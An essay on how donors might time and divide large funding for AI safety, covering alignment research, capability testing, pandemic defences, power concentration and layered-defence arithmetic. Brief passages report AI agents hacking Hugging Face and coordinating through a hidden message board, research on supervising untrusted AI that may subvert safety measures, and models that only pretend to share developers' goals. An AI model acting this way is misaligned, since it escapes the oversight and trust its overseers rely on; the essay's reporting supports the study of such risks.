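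Spending billions of dollars could require many organisations and employees. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for about 6 organisations the size of the Gates Foundation, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. If an AI safety organisation spends $300,000 a year per employee, including overheads, $3.7 billion would pay for more than 12,000 people for a year. Spending some of the money on computing power would lower that number, but people would still be needed to decide what to run.

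Carol N argues that new organisations take time to work out what to do, gain each other's trust and earn legitimacy with outsiders. Grants made now also give funders results to learn from and practice at giving. Carol N cites MacKenzie Scott as the classic case of a donor who went quickly from small sums to huge ones, doubts that this works well in practice, and therefore sees little difference between ordinary giving and what MacAskill classes as spending to prepare for later giving. If that is right, the two sides disagree less about what to fund than you would expect from their percentages.

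Some physical work has long lead times that AI research alone cannot remove. In the forum discussion, the commenter Denkenberger gives the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work done well before AGI because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI gets close.

But people can also exaggerate how quickly early money can help. In Manifund's own newsletter, Carol N suggests giving $100 million to the individual grantmakers on its platform, about 17 times what Manifund gave in 2025. A programme that grew this fast would face the same shortage of good projects and experienced people that the new donors will face later.

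Coefficient Giving also favours early funding, because organisations take time to expand. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger said that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to the coming donations. The largest existing funder is thus giving sooner because it expects money from others, as in the two-period example.

Coefficient is also spending quickly outside AI safety. It has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, an average of $1.5 billion a year. That is three times Ransohoff's annual figure of roughly $500 million for GiveWell. A three-year commitment gives charities time to hire staff and order supplies before the last of the money arrives. If Anthropic's donors later give heavily to the same charities, Coefficient's money will also have done more good than if it had come later.

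Global health can absorb such sums more easily than AI safety because its programmes already exist. A charity that distributes malaria nets in ten districts can move into an eleventh with methods it has already tested. Reich recommends that undecided donors give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, or to a charity that GiveWell recommends. Berger compares the expected new giving with the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, which were also about $40 billion a year. Donors could start by replacing some of the lost programmes. But donors who want to reduce AI risk may find that the work they want to fund does not exist yet.

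If AI removes the hiring bottleneck, the doubling laboratory loses much of its advantage, because a donor could buy $32 million of work in 2030 even if nobody had started in 2026. Earning governments' trust, learning what works and constructing buildings would still take time. Early money is therefore most valuable for organisations that need these things, and least valuable for desk research that future AI could do cheaply.

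### Donors who give before the new money arrives

Some people who work on AI safety want more individual donors to give quickly, before the large new funders are ready. Projects often wait three to six months for an established funder to decide. New foundations will need time to hire staff, and will probably begin by choosing among existing organisations. A donor who starts an organisation in 2026 can therefore influence where much larger sums go in 2028.

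Some small donors already give this way. In an essay on the EA Forum Podcast (2026), a donor who left a large technology company for a non-profit describes giving much less money than before but a larger share of their income. One reason is that money spent now can help set up organisations that will spend future donations better. The more important reason is that transformative AI may arrive very soon, and the donor wants to influence how it goes.

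The choice is simpler for a small donor than for a large one because one person's gift hardly changes the total spent in either round. A small donor should therefore give everything in the round where the next dollar does more good. This is the first round if AI investments grow twofold or tenfold and saved money has an even chance of becoming useless. The result is reliable only if the donor can find projects that big funders are missing or cannot reach in time.

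A donor whose money is not available yet can sometimes get money to AI safety early through a donor swap. A second donor gives to AI safety now, and in exchange the first promises to give later to a cause the second prefers. The second donor has to trust that the promise will hold if the first changes their mind or loses money.

An Anthropic employee could also borrow against future giving. Someone who expects to donate $1 million after the company goes public might borrow $200,000 to support a new laboratory now. If the shares rise tenfold, repaying the loan with interest takes only a small part of the gain. If the company collapses, as FTX did, the donor still owes the $200,000.

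## The layers of protection that money can buy

After deciding how much to give and when, a donor has to choose what to fund. In the report *The Foundation Layer*, Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that tries to improve how institutions make decisions, sorts the options into five areas. John also manages a fund that makes grants in all five, according to the Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*.

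John's areas mostly correspond to dangers, while Coefficient Giving sorts its AI grants by what the work does. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide these grants into visibility (finding out what advanced AI can do and where it is heading), safeguards (technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes) and capacity (the people and organisations that do this work).

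| John's area | Examples | Closest Coefficient category |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science | Research on making AI follow instructions reliably | Safeguards |
| Nonproliferation and verification | Protecting models from theft, tracking chips, checking compliance with treaties | Safeguards, with tests of models under visibility |
| Defensive technology | Clean indoor air and other protection against pandemics | A separate biosecurity programme |
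| Avoiding concentration of power | Audits of models, human oversight, new economic rules | None of its own |
| Talent and infrastructure | Training courses, fellowships, shared data | Capacity |

A portfolio that looks complete under one scheme can have a gap under the other. A funder could give equally to visibility, safeguards and capacity and still spend nothing on concentration of power. A funder could also cover all five areas on John's list and neglect journalism, which Berger and Oehlsen count as visibility. Journalism is getting some money, though. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend that amount on coverage of AI.

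### Alignment science

A grant for alignment research pays for researchers and computing power. It lowers the risk only if the researchers find a method that makes models do what people intend, and a company uses that method on a system that would otherwise have been dangerous.

The largest grant of this kind went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that started in June 2026 and announced its $160 million a month later, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. This is a sensible way to fund a new organisation, which can't know in its first month how many good researchers it will attract.

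Resolution will pay salaries well above academic levels and buy computing power so that AI systems can do part of the theoretical work. Theory with many steps is usually useful only if AGI comes late, so the plan depends on AI now being able to speed up those steps. Theory suits this approach because a computer can check a proof, whereas a model can score better on an experimental measure of safety without becoming any safer. But a valid proof may describe a simplified system and be of little use for understanding the real one. Resolution is too new to have results. It would also count evidence that alignment is very hard as a success, but such evidence would lower the risk only if companies or governments slowed down in response.

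The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has spread its money much more widely. Its Alignment Project drew over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, Stanford researchers try to make the outcome of training more predictable. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and total over £27 million, an average of about £450,000, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

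OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that total, or $7.5 million according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. At the same exchange rate, the whole round cost about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. $160 million would fund about 265 projects at the British average cost, but the institute found only 101 proposals worth a full application. The 41 finalists it turned down would have cost about $25 million. Some were presumably weak, but a donor looking for alignment projects to fund could start by asking about them. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round, but the project's site now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

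Redwood Research works on a fallback in case alignment fails. It studies how developers can supervise an AI system they do not trust, so that safety measures hold even if the system tries to subvert them. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. It has since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

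This work can produce useful results sooner than theory because companies can apply it to models they already use, and the UK AI Security Institute now does the same kind of research. Redwood's most visible result is its part in investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. The investigation showed that outsiders with the right skills could get access to a company after a failure, but not that Redwood's methods would have prevented the failure.

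Researchers can test these methods only on models weaker than the ones they fear. A method that works in 2026 may fail on a system that can recognise the test or outwit its supervisors. Funders therefore have good reason to support several approaches that would fail for different reasons, as well as protection that doesn't depend on alignment.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

People need to know that a model has a dangerous capability before they can contain it. Companies cannot fully predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they and government institutes test it before release. Finding a dangerous capability reduces the risk if it leads the company to add safeguards, secure the model better or delay the release.

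These tests are cheap compared with alignment research. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a July 2024 grant of $2,937,000 that paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Its *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* describes a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that led to LAB-Bench, which tests how well models can do biology research. According to Coefficient Giving, evaluators now use both benchmarks to test frontier models before release.

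Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. The hardest Cybench tasks took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. AI World traces the rise in scores from about 17 percent to 100 percent, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached on the first attempt, less than two years after the grant. The grant cost about $140,000 for each month until a model got a perfect score. Such a score shows that a model has the abilities tested, but not how far its abilities extend beyond them.

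Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes a three-year, $3.39 million grant, starting in June 2025, for a newer test that covers every stage of a cyberattack. If models master this test as fast as they mastered Cybench, it will be out of date more than a year before the grant ends. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a Stanford report's finding that, across the field, tests meant to last for years now last for months. A funder should therefore budget for tests as a running cost.

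Some of the best purchases in this area are small. According to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, $37,000 was enough for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to study how a group of experts performs on its virology test. Comparing an AI model with a team of virologists gives a more realistic idea of its abilities than comparing it with one virologist working alone.

Epoch AI publishes data on computing power, model abilities and the economics of AI. Coefficient is giving it $68 million over three years, which will roughly triple its capacity. That is about $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times the yearly average of the previous four years. Governments and newspapers cite Epoch's work. In June 2026 it checked whether Anthropic's Mythos models were as good at hacking as the company claimed. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch found a real jump in the ability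 to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell whether the models had become much better at finding flaws, because people had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Such checks help governments respond to real advances and ignore hype, though nobody can say how much they lower the chance of a disaster.

Tests also don't prevent theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Coefficient has funded two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to study how thieves might steal weights and how chips could enforce limits on their own use. A study of theft can be useful within months if a company acts on it, but changes to chips take years because manufacturers have to redesign them and buyers keep using the old ones.

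Chips also make international agreements on AI easier to verify. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can inspect software. Without such information, countries may race against a threat that doesn't exist. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* gives the example of the "missile gap" of the 1950s. US experts believed the Soviet Union had a stockpile of intercontinental missiles, so the US hurried to build its own. US intelligence later found that the Soviets had only four when the build-up began, while the US had about forty.

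Verification is of little use if no government wants an agreement. David Dalrymple, who used to work on a British programme for provably safe AI, now considers global coordination on safe AI use implausible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). His view is a strong objection to funding tools that can only check a treaty, but a weaker one to funding monitoring tools that a single government could also use. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) calls for more investment in hardware governance and supervisory monitoring so that governments can respond to an AI crisis at home. Governments will also need tools that already work if a crisis changes their minds about a treaty.

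### Defences against pandemics

Defensive technology protects people even if someone has already misused AI. Its main target is a pandemic that starts with an engineered pathogen. Clean indoor air is one of the simplest defences, since it works against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. Better ventilation, filters or far-ultraviolet lamps can provide it. Far-ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria in the air but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes, so the lamps can run while people are in the room.

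In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of infectious particles is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces dirty air. If ventilation changes the air twice an hour and lamps remove as many live germs as ten more air changes would, the total rises from 2 to the equivalent of 12 air changes an hour, and people in the room breathe in about a sixth as many live germs.

The equipment's effect on an epidemic depends on how many rooms have it. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others, 60 percent of infections happen in shared indoor spaces, and the equipment prevents 80 percent of infections in the spaces that have it. With equipment in half of all shared spaces, each person infects 1.14 others, so the epidemic slows but keeps growing. With equipment in 90 percent of them, the number falls to 0.85 and the epidemic dies out. If each person would otherwise infect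 3 others, equipment in 90 percent of shared spaces lowers the number only to 1.7, and the epidemic keeps growing.

Philanthropists cannot pay for coverage on that scale. If it costs $1,000 to fit out a room, the first $150 million of Coefficient's biosecurity grants for 2026 would equip 150,000 rooms, a small fraction of the rooms in any large country. Donors can do more by paying for safety studies, building standards and trials that persuade governments and employers to buy the equipment themselves. A safety study might take a year or two, but fitting out most of a country's buildings could take decades. A stockpile of good masks would protect essential workers sooner.

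There is strong laboratory evidence that light from far-ultraviolet lamps kills airborne germs, but it is much less certain how many infections the lamps prevent among people who spend the rest of the day in untreated rooms. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so they cannot replace ventilation.

People also disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers by groups that Coefficient has funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a difficult written test, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. Written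 answers don't prove that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. But donors can fund clean air without settling this question, because clean air also prevents influenza and other natural diseases.

### Preventing concentration of power

John's fourth area includes audits of models, AI for social coordination, human oversight of advanced AI and the design of economic mechanisms. Each could make it harder for a small group to take or keep control. An audit might reveal that a model secretly favours the company or official who controls it. Human oversight keeps people in armies and civil services, where they can refuse illegal orders. Coordination tools could help millions of people negotiate and organise almost as easily as a small elite can. New economic rules could give people a share of the income from AI if they can no longer earn much from their own work.

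Few grants in this area have a track record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness tracks together had at most $8 million in 2026, a twentieth of Resolution's grant. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists concentration of power among the neglected problems effective altruism should take on. More money is coming for the economic part. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes a programme that will fund independent measurement and forecasts of AI's economic effects, as well as help for workers. Better data could be ready within a year or two, but a new system for sharing income would probably take much longer because it needs laws and public support.

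Of these protections, audits are the closest to practical use. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls for independent institutions to evaluate model safety and for public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely. According to Zaremba in *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, the programme behind it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, though that sum also has to cover the programme's other aims. Money is only part of the problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff list specialised outside auditors among the organisations the field still lacks, and say that good applications have not arrived for many critical gaps.

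Audits work only if auditors have access, but a company that wants to hide something can refuse them and a government that intends to seize power can expel them. Audits therefore protect people mainly where a law requires them and courts enforce it. Coordination tools have a similar weakness, since a ruling group could use them too. Donors to this layer mostly pay for early research and prototypes. The argument for funding it is that so little money has gone into it and institutions are much harder to build once power is concentrated.

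### Talent and infrastructure

Every other layer needs people. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has trained more than 4,500 professionals, including some who now work at the United Nations and large AI companies. MATS takes fewer people and pairs them with experienced researchers. It reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

Training programmes are cheap compared with research laboratories. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for a course that teaches machine-learning engineers the skills for alignment work. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

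The MATS figure overstates what the programme adds, because people who apply already want to work in the field. Suppose it costs $50,000 to train each of 100 participants and 80 of them enter the field. The programme then appears to cost $62,500 per new researcher. If 60 of those 80 would have entered anyway, it has added only 20, at $250,000 each, which may still be a good price. A programme could estimate how many participants would have entered anyway by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place.

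Because there is a one in three chance of AGI by 2029, funding programmes for people who already have most of the skills is safer than funding courses for beginners. An engineer who changes fields could contribute within months, and an experienced manager could let a small laboratory hire faster.

Many people who receive this training take jobs at AI companies. Coefficient counts these jobs as a success because companies need staff who care about safety. Experienced people also join these companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes leading a research team at Open Philanthropy on how much is at stake in AI, then joining Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models. Someone in such a job may make a widely used system safer, but may also help the company build more powerful systems sooner.

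### The charge that safety work speeds up AI

The same worry applies to research. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Those products brought in investment, which paid for more powerful models. Campos and Schiff see a structural tension in this kind of philanthropy because it tries both to advance AI and to make it safe.

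A government can use LAB-Bench scores, for example, to see whether a model has become dangerous, but a developer can also use them to make the model more capable. The grant for the test went to FutureHouse, whose mission is to build AI that can conduct scientific research, and the funder knew it was paying people who wanted to speed up the capability it was trying to measure. Edison Scientific, which now develops the test, shares FutureHouse's aim, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) presents LAB-Bench as a way to measure progress towards automating discovery.

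Berger and Oehlsen accept that safety can speed up progress by making a technology more useful and more acceptable to the public, and they see this partly as a benefit. A disaster could halt progress altogether, and Coefficient also funds work to speed up science, such as using AI to develop vaccines for hepatitis C and syphilis. This reply will satisfy a donor who wants AI to advance as fast as it safely can, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare.

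For that donor, a grant makes sense only if it lowers the risk by more than the lost time raises it, and even a small speed-up can matter. Suppose that an extra year before AGI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The more favourable assumption in the earlier comparison with malaria nets was that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. At that rate, a grant of $160 million lowers it by 0.0016 percentage points, and bringing AGI forward by 14 hours would cancel the benefit. If the money were ten times as effective, it would take a speed-up of about six days.

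The likely speed-up may be smaller still. According to Berger and Oehlsen, companies spent over $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. If $200 billion buys a year of progress, and a $160 million safety grant contributed as much per dollar, the grant would bring AGI forward by about seven hours. If only a tenth of the work helped make AI more powerful, the figure would be about 40 minutes. Companies now spend much more than in 2024, which lowers both figures.

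This calculation assumes that progress depends only on money. A single good idea can be worth far more than the grant that paid for it, as human feedback was. Defenders of the calculation reply that companies would soon have found that idea themselves because they needed it to sell their products. This is plausible for methods with an obvious commercial use, but those methods need charity least. The best alignment grants fund work that makes AI safer and that companies have little reason to pay for.

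A donor who still finds the speed-up argument persuasive can put more money into other layers. Cleaner air, better masks and tools for counting chips don't make AI more powerful. Protecting models from theft may even slow the race, since rivals who cannot copy a leading model have to do the research themselves.

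## How to divide money between the layers

How much safety a donor gains by funding several layers depends on whether those layers guard against the same threat and how often they fail together.

### The arithmetic of layered defence

Suppose that three layers guard against one threat and each fails 30 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. Now add a 10 percent chance of a single cause that defeats all three at once. The chance that the threat gets through becomes:

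0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 12.4 percent

The common cause accounts for about four fifths of that figure. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would lower the total only to 10.7 percent, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 7.6 percent.

Engineers describe this problem with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default model of common-cause failure in industrial safety standards. Even a low beta factor matters. If each of the three layers fails 30 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, all three fail together about 5 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate if their failures were independent. People who recommend layers rarely do this calculation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes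 the same criticism about defences against attacks on AI systems.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques for shared weaknesses by comparing them against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on another AI's feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are three of the cheapest techniques, and they share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

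Two other techniques complement each other much better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations directly, and it holds up under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Under six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two holds up. The comparison is exploratory and rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that developers had trained with debate. A donor can still use it by asking any new alignment group what would make its method fail, and whether the methods the donor already funds would fail too.

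A less reliable layer can be the better purchase if it is more likely to work when the existing layer fails. Suppose the existing layer fails 30 percent of the time. A donor could add a layer that fails 20 percent of the time overall but half the time when the existing one has failed, so both would fail together 15 percent of the time. A layer that fails 40 percent of the time, independently of the existing one, would lower that figure to 12 percent.

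Pandemic defence shows how the layers of a sensible plan can fail for the same reason. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, has a plan with four parts: protective equipment such as reusable masks, buildings hardened against germs, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid development of medical countermeasures. All four address the same threat, so if they failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be the product of their failure rates. However, people put on masks and start developing medicines only after someone notices the outbreak. A germ that spreads unnoticed for months could therefore defeat detection, masks and medicines together, although air cleaning that runs all the time would still work.

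Physicists deliberately build independent protection into dangerous machines. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system at the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that can shut equipment down independently of the system that normally runs it. Yet even experts at CERN misjudged a danger. In 2008 an electrical fault in its main accelerator released helium much faster than an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Nobody understands advanced AI as well as those physicists understood the accelerator's magnets, so a donor should be suspicious of any calculated failure rate as low as 2.7 percent.

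Failure rates cannot be multiplied when layers guard against different threats. Alignment research would not stop a terrorist who uses an obedient model, nor would clean air stop a coup. Suppose that a misaligned AI, an engineered pandemic and an attempt to seize power each have a 10 percent chance of arising. If a single layer guards against each threat and fails 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one threat gets through is about 9 percent. If all three layers worked against all three threats, that chance would be under 1 percent.

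Most of the layers a donor can fund are closer to the 9 percent case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends overlapping defences for AI but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents. A donor should first list the threats, then count how many layers guard against each. A threat with no protection deserves attention even if the portfolio looks well diversified.

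### Why spreading money can maximise expected results

Unlike an investor, a donor who only wants the best expected result has no reason to accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. Such a donor should value a grant that is certain to do 10 units of good the same as one with a 10 percent chance of doing 100. They also shouldn't fund a weak layer just to be sure that something succeeds.

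Diminishing returns give this donor a different reason to diversify. Once the best alignment teams have all the staff they can use, the next million may do more good in biosecurity, even if alignment is the more important problem.

Uncertainty about which work will succeed strengthens the case for splitting money when one success is enough. Suppose $50 million gives a research approach a 20 percent chance of solving a problem, and $100 million gives it a 30 percent chance. Splitting $100 million between two independent approaches gives a 36 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8²). If both approaches depend on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the split gives a 20 percent chance, and the donor would do better to back one fully for a 30 percent chance.

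Small grants can also help donors decide where to make larger ones. Suppose a donor has $10 million, and familiar work does 2 units of good per million. Untested work has a 10 percent chance of doing 10 units per million and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 1. Putting everything into the familiar work yields 20 units. If the donor instead spends $1 million to find out whether the untested work succeeds, then puts the other $9 million into whichever does more good, the expected total is about 26 units. The trial is therefore worth its cost, even though the untested work does less good on average.

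Coefficient first funded the training programme MATS in 2019 with a small trial grant of $250,000, when MATS was a side project of some people linked to a Stanford student initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 scholars in each of several cohorts a year and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. But that growth took years, and with a one in three chance of AGI by the end of 2029, a trial is most useful if it produces an answer within months.

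### Dividing $100 million among four layers

A donor can turn these ideas into budget shares by judging how important each layer is and how quickly its returns diminish. The example below uses invented importance scores and the areas of the Effective Institutions Project's fund, except talent and infrastructure, which support all the others.

If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in a layer is worth the layer's importance divided by the money already spent there. The best split makes this value equal across layers, so each layer's share is proportional to its importance. If alignment has an importance of 3 and the other three layers have 2, 2 and 1, alignment gets three eighths of the money.

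If returns are proportional to spending raised to the power a, each layer's share is proportional to its importance score raised to the power 1/(1 − a). For square-root returns, a is 0.5, so the shares are proportional to the squares of the scores, which are 9, 4, 4 and 1. The table also includes the exponent of 0.3 from the earlier spending models.

| Layer | Importance | Logarithmic returns | Exponent of 0.3 | Square-root returns |
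|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | $37.5M | $42.9M | $50.0M |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | 2 | $25.0M | $24.1M | $22.2M |
| Defences against pandemics | 2 | $25.0M | $24.1M | $22.2M |
| Preventing concentration of power | 1 | $12.5M | $8.9M | $5.6M |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more money goes to the most important layer. With an exponent of 0.9, alignment would get 97 percent.

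The exact curve matters less than it appears to from the table. If returns follow the square root, a donor who uses the logarithmic split loses about 1 percent of the achievable good. An even split loses 6 percent, and giving everything to alignment loses 29 percent. Misjudging importance can lead to larger losses. If concentration of power should have scored 3 instead of 1, the square-root split would lose 8 percent and the logarithmic split 4 percent. A donor who doubts the scores should therefore stay close to the logarithmic split.

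A donor who doubts the scores can still use the calculation, because with logarithmic returns they can average the scores they find plausible. For example, a donor torn between giving alignment five eighths of the money and giving it one eighth should give it three eighths.

The same split can result when the layers guard against the same threat. Suppose that 1 percent more spending lowers the failure rate by 0.3 percent in one layer, 0.2 percent in two others and 0.1 percent in the last. If the layers fail independently, splitting $100 million into $37.5 million, $25 million, $25 million and $12.5 million minimises the chance that all four fail. A shared cause that makes all four fail together leaves these shares unchanged, but it limits how much safety the $100 million can buy.

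### Adjusting for timelines and for other funders

If AGI arrives by the end of 2029, some of this year's money will not have had time to work. Suppose that in that case the money would achieve 80 percent of its normal effect in keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, 50 percent in alignment and pandemic defences, and 20 percent in preventing concentration of power, where new institutions take years to build. The donor multiplies each score by the expected share of the normal effect. With a 33 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029, alignment's score falls from 3 to 3 × (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5), or about 2.5.

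With logarithmic returns, the split is then about $37 million for alignment, $27.6 million for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, $24.6 million for pandemic defences and $10.9 million for preventing concentration of power. At a 70 percent chance of early AGI, which Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies, the amounts in the same order are $36 million, $31.8 million, $24 million and $8.1 million. Even this large change in timelines moves less than $7 million into any layer. Timelines probably matter more for choosing grants within a layer, such as funding masks instead of refitted buildings.

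Other funders' spending can change the answer completely. Suppose that they already give $300 million, mostly to alignment, and the donor adds $100 million. Again with logarithmic returns and the original scores, the amounts in millions of dollars are:

| Layer | Others give | Ideal split of all $400M | Donor's best $100M | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 200 | 150 | 0 | 200 |
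| Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | 60 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Defences against pandemics | 30 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Preventing concentration of power | 10 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The donor gives nothing to the layer judged most important, because other funders already spend more than the ideal amount on it. The donor divides the money among the other three layers in the ratio 2 to 2 to 1.

A small donor's best split is even more extreme. The next dollar is worth 3/200 in alignment, 2/60 in keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, 2/30 in pandemic defences and 1/10 in preventing concentration of power. A donor with up to $5 million should therefore give it all to preventing concentration of power, even though that layer is judged least important. This makes the field as a whole better diversified, although the donor funds only one layer. Once that layer's funding reaches $15 million,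 the next dollar does as much good in pandemic defences.

Small donors can overfund a gap if they all respond to it at once. If ten donors each gave $5 million to prevent concentration of power, total funding for that work would rise from $10 million to $60 million, well past the ideal. Large funders may also respond to a new donor by moving their own money elsewhere. A donor can avoid some of these problems by announcing grants early and asking the largest funders what they plan to do.

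A funding gap may also exist because nobody has proposed good work. Some spending also comes from outside philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation notes that AI companies invest substantial resources in the safety of their own models, so alignment is less neglected than grant totals suggest, at least for methods that companies find useful.

A well-funded layer can still have gaps that a small grant could fill, and a donor who looks only at each layer's total funding can miss them. For example, Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of AI test results. The coalition, which has 400 members, built a data standard for comparing test results across models and laboratories. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the standard.

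### What funders actually pay for

Few funders publish their spending by type of work, so outsiders have to classify grants themselves. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, mostly from their names, and warned that the result contained errors. Of the $28 million granted so far that year, 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks. Spending on all other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and was on track for $11 million in 2024.

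With logarithmic returns, a 68 percent share for evaluations makes sense only if doubling their funding is worth about twice as much as doubling funding for all other technical safety work. The analyst doubted that it was. Evaluations might show exactly when dangerous systems appear without persuading anyone to act or stopping anyone from building them.

The share seems to have come from how Open Philanthropy sought applications rather than from such a judgment. In a comment on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis and explained that many of the grants came from one call for work on evaluations. A funder that issues a call for one kind of work can thus shift its portfolio substantially without deciding on a split. Another commenter pointed out that the analysis undercounted training of researchers because much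 of it was in a separate programme.

Coefficient has since corrected much of the imbalance. In 2025 it called for proposals on several research directions, and technical safety's share of its spending on technical safety, security and field-building rose from 27 to 45 percent. Outsiders would still struggle to break down this spending accurately. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 184 grants for 2025 in the public list of Coefficient's main AI fund, but Coefficient counts more than 200 grants in technical safety alone.

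Biosecurity is easier to compare. In 2025, it made up 16 percent of Coefficient Giving's combined commitments to biosecurity and these kinds of AI safety work. It made up 8 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined funding for biosecurity and AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In the $100 million example, pandemic defences get 25 percent. The lower real shares may be reasonable, since governments also pay for protection against pandemics and the example's scores are only illustrations.

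Preventing concentration of power gets 12.5 percent in the example but far less in practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two tracks for it had at most $8 million in 2026, about 0.4 percent of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety. Even if others spend ten times as much on work labeled policy research or auditing, for example, the share is below 5 percent. A funder who thinks the problem is at least a tenth as important as all the others combined should want more money spent on it, provided that someone can use it well.

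### The case for a few large bets

In the example, a donor who puts everything into one layer loses 29 percent of the achievable good. This figure assumes that the first dollars in a layer do the most good, which some funders and historians of science would reject. A new field may need years of generous support before it produces anything. If each of four layers achieved nothing until it had $40 million, an even split of $100 million would give each layer $25 million and achieve nothing.

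Hits-based giving is the best-known argument for taking large risks in philanthropy. Open Philanthropy adopted the idea from venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. It was willing to make grants that were more than 90 percent likely to fail if the potential success was large enough. It also expected the best opportunities to look unpromising to most experts, because others would already have funded anything with strong evidence behind it.

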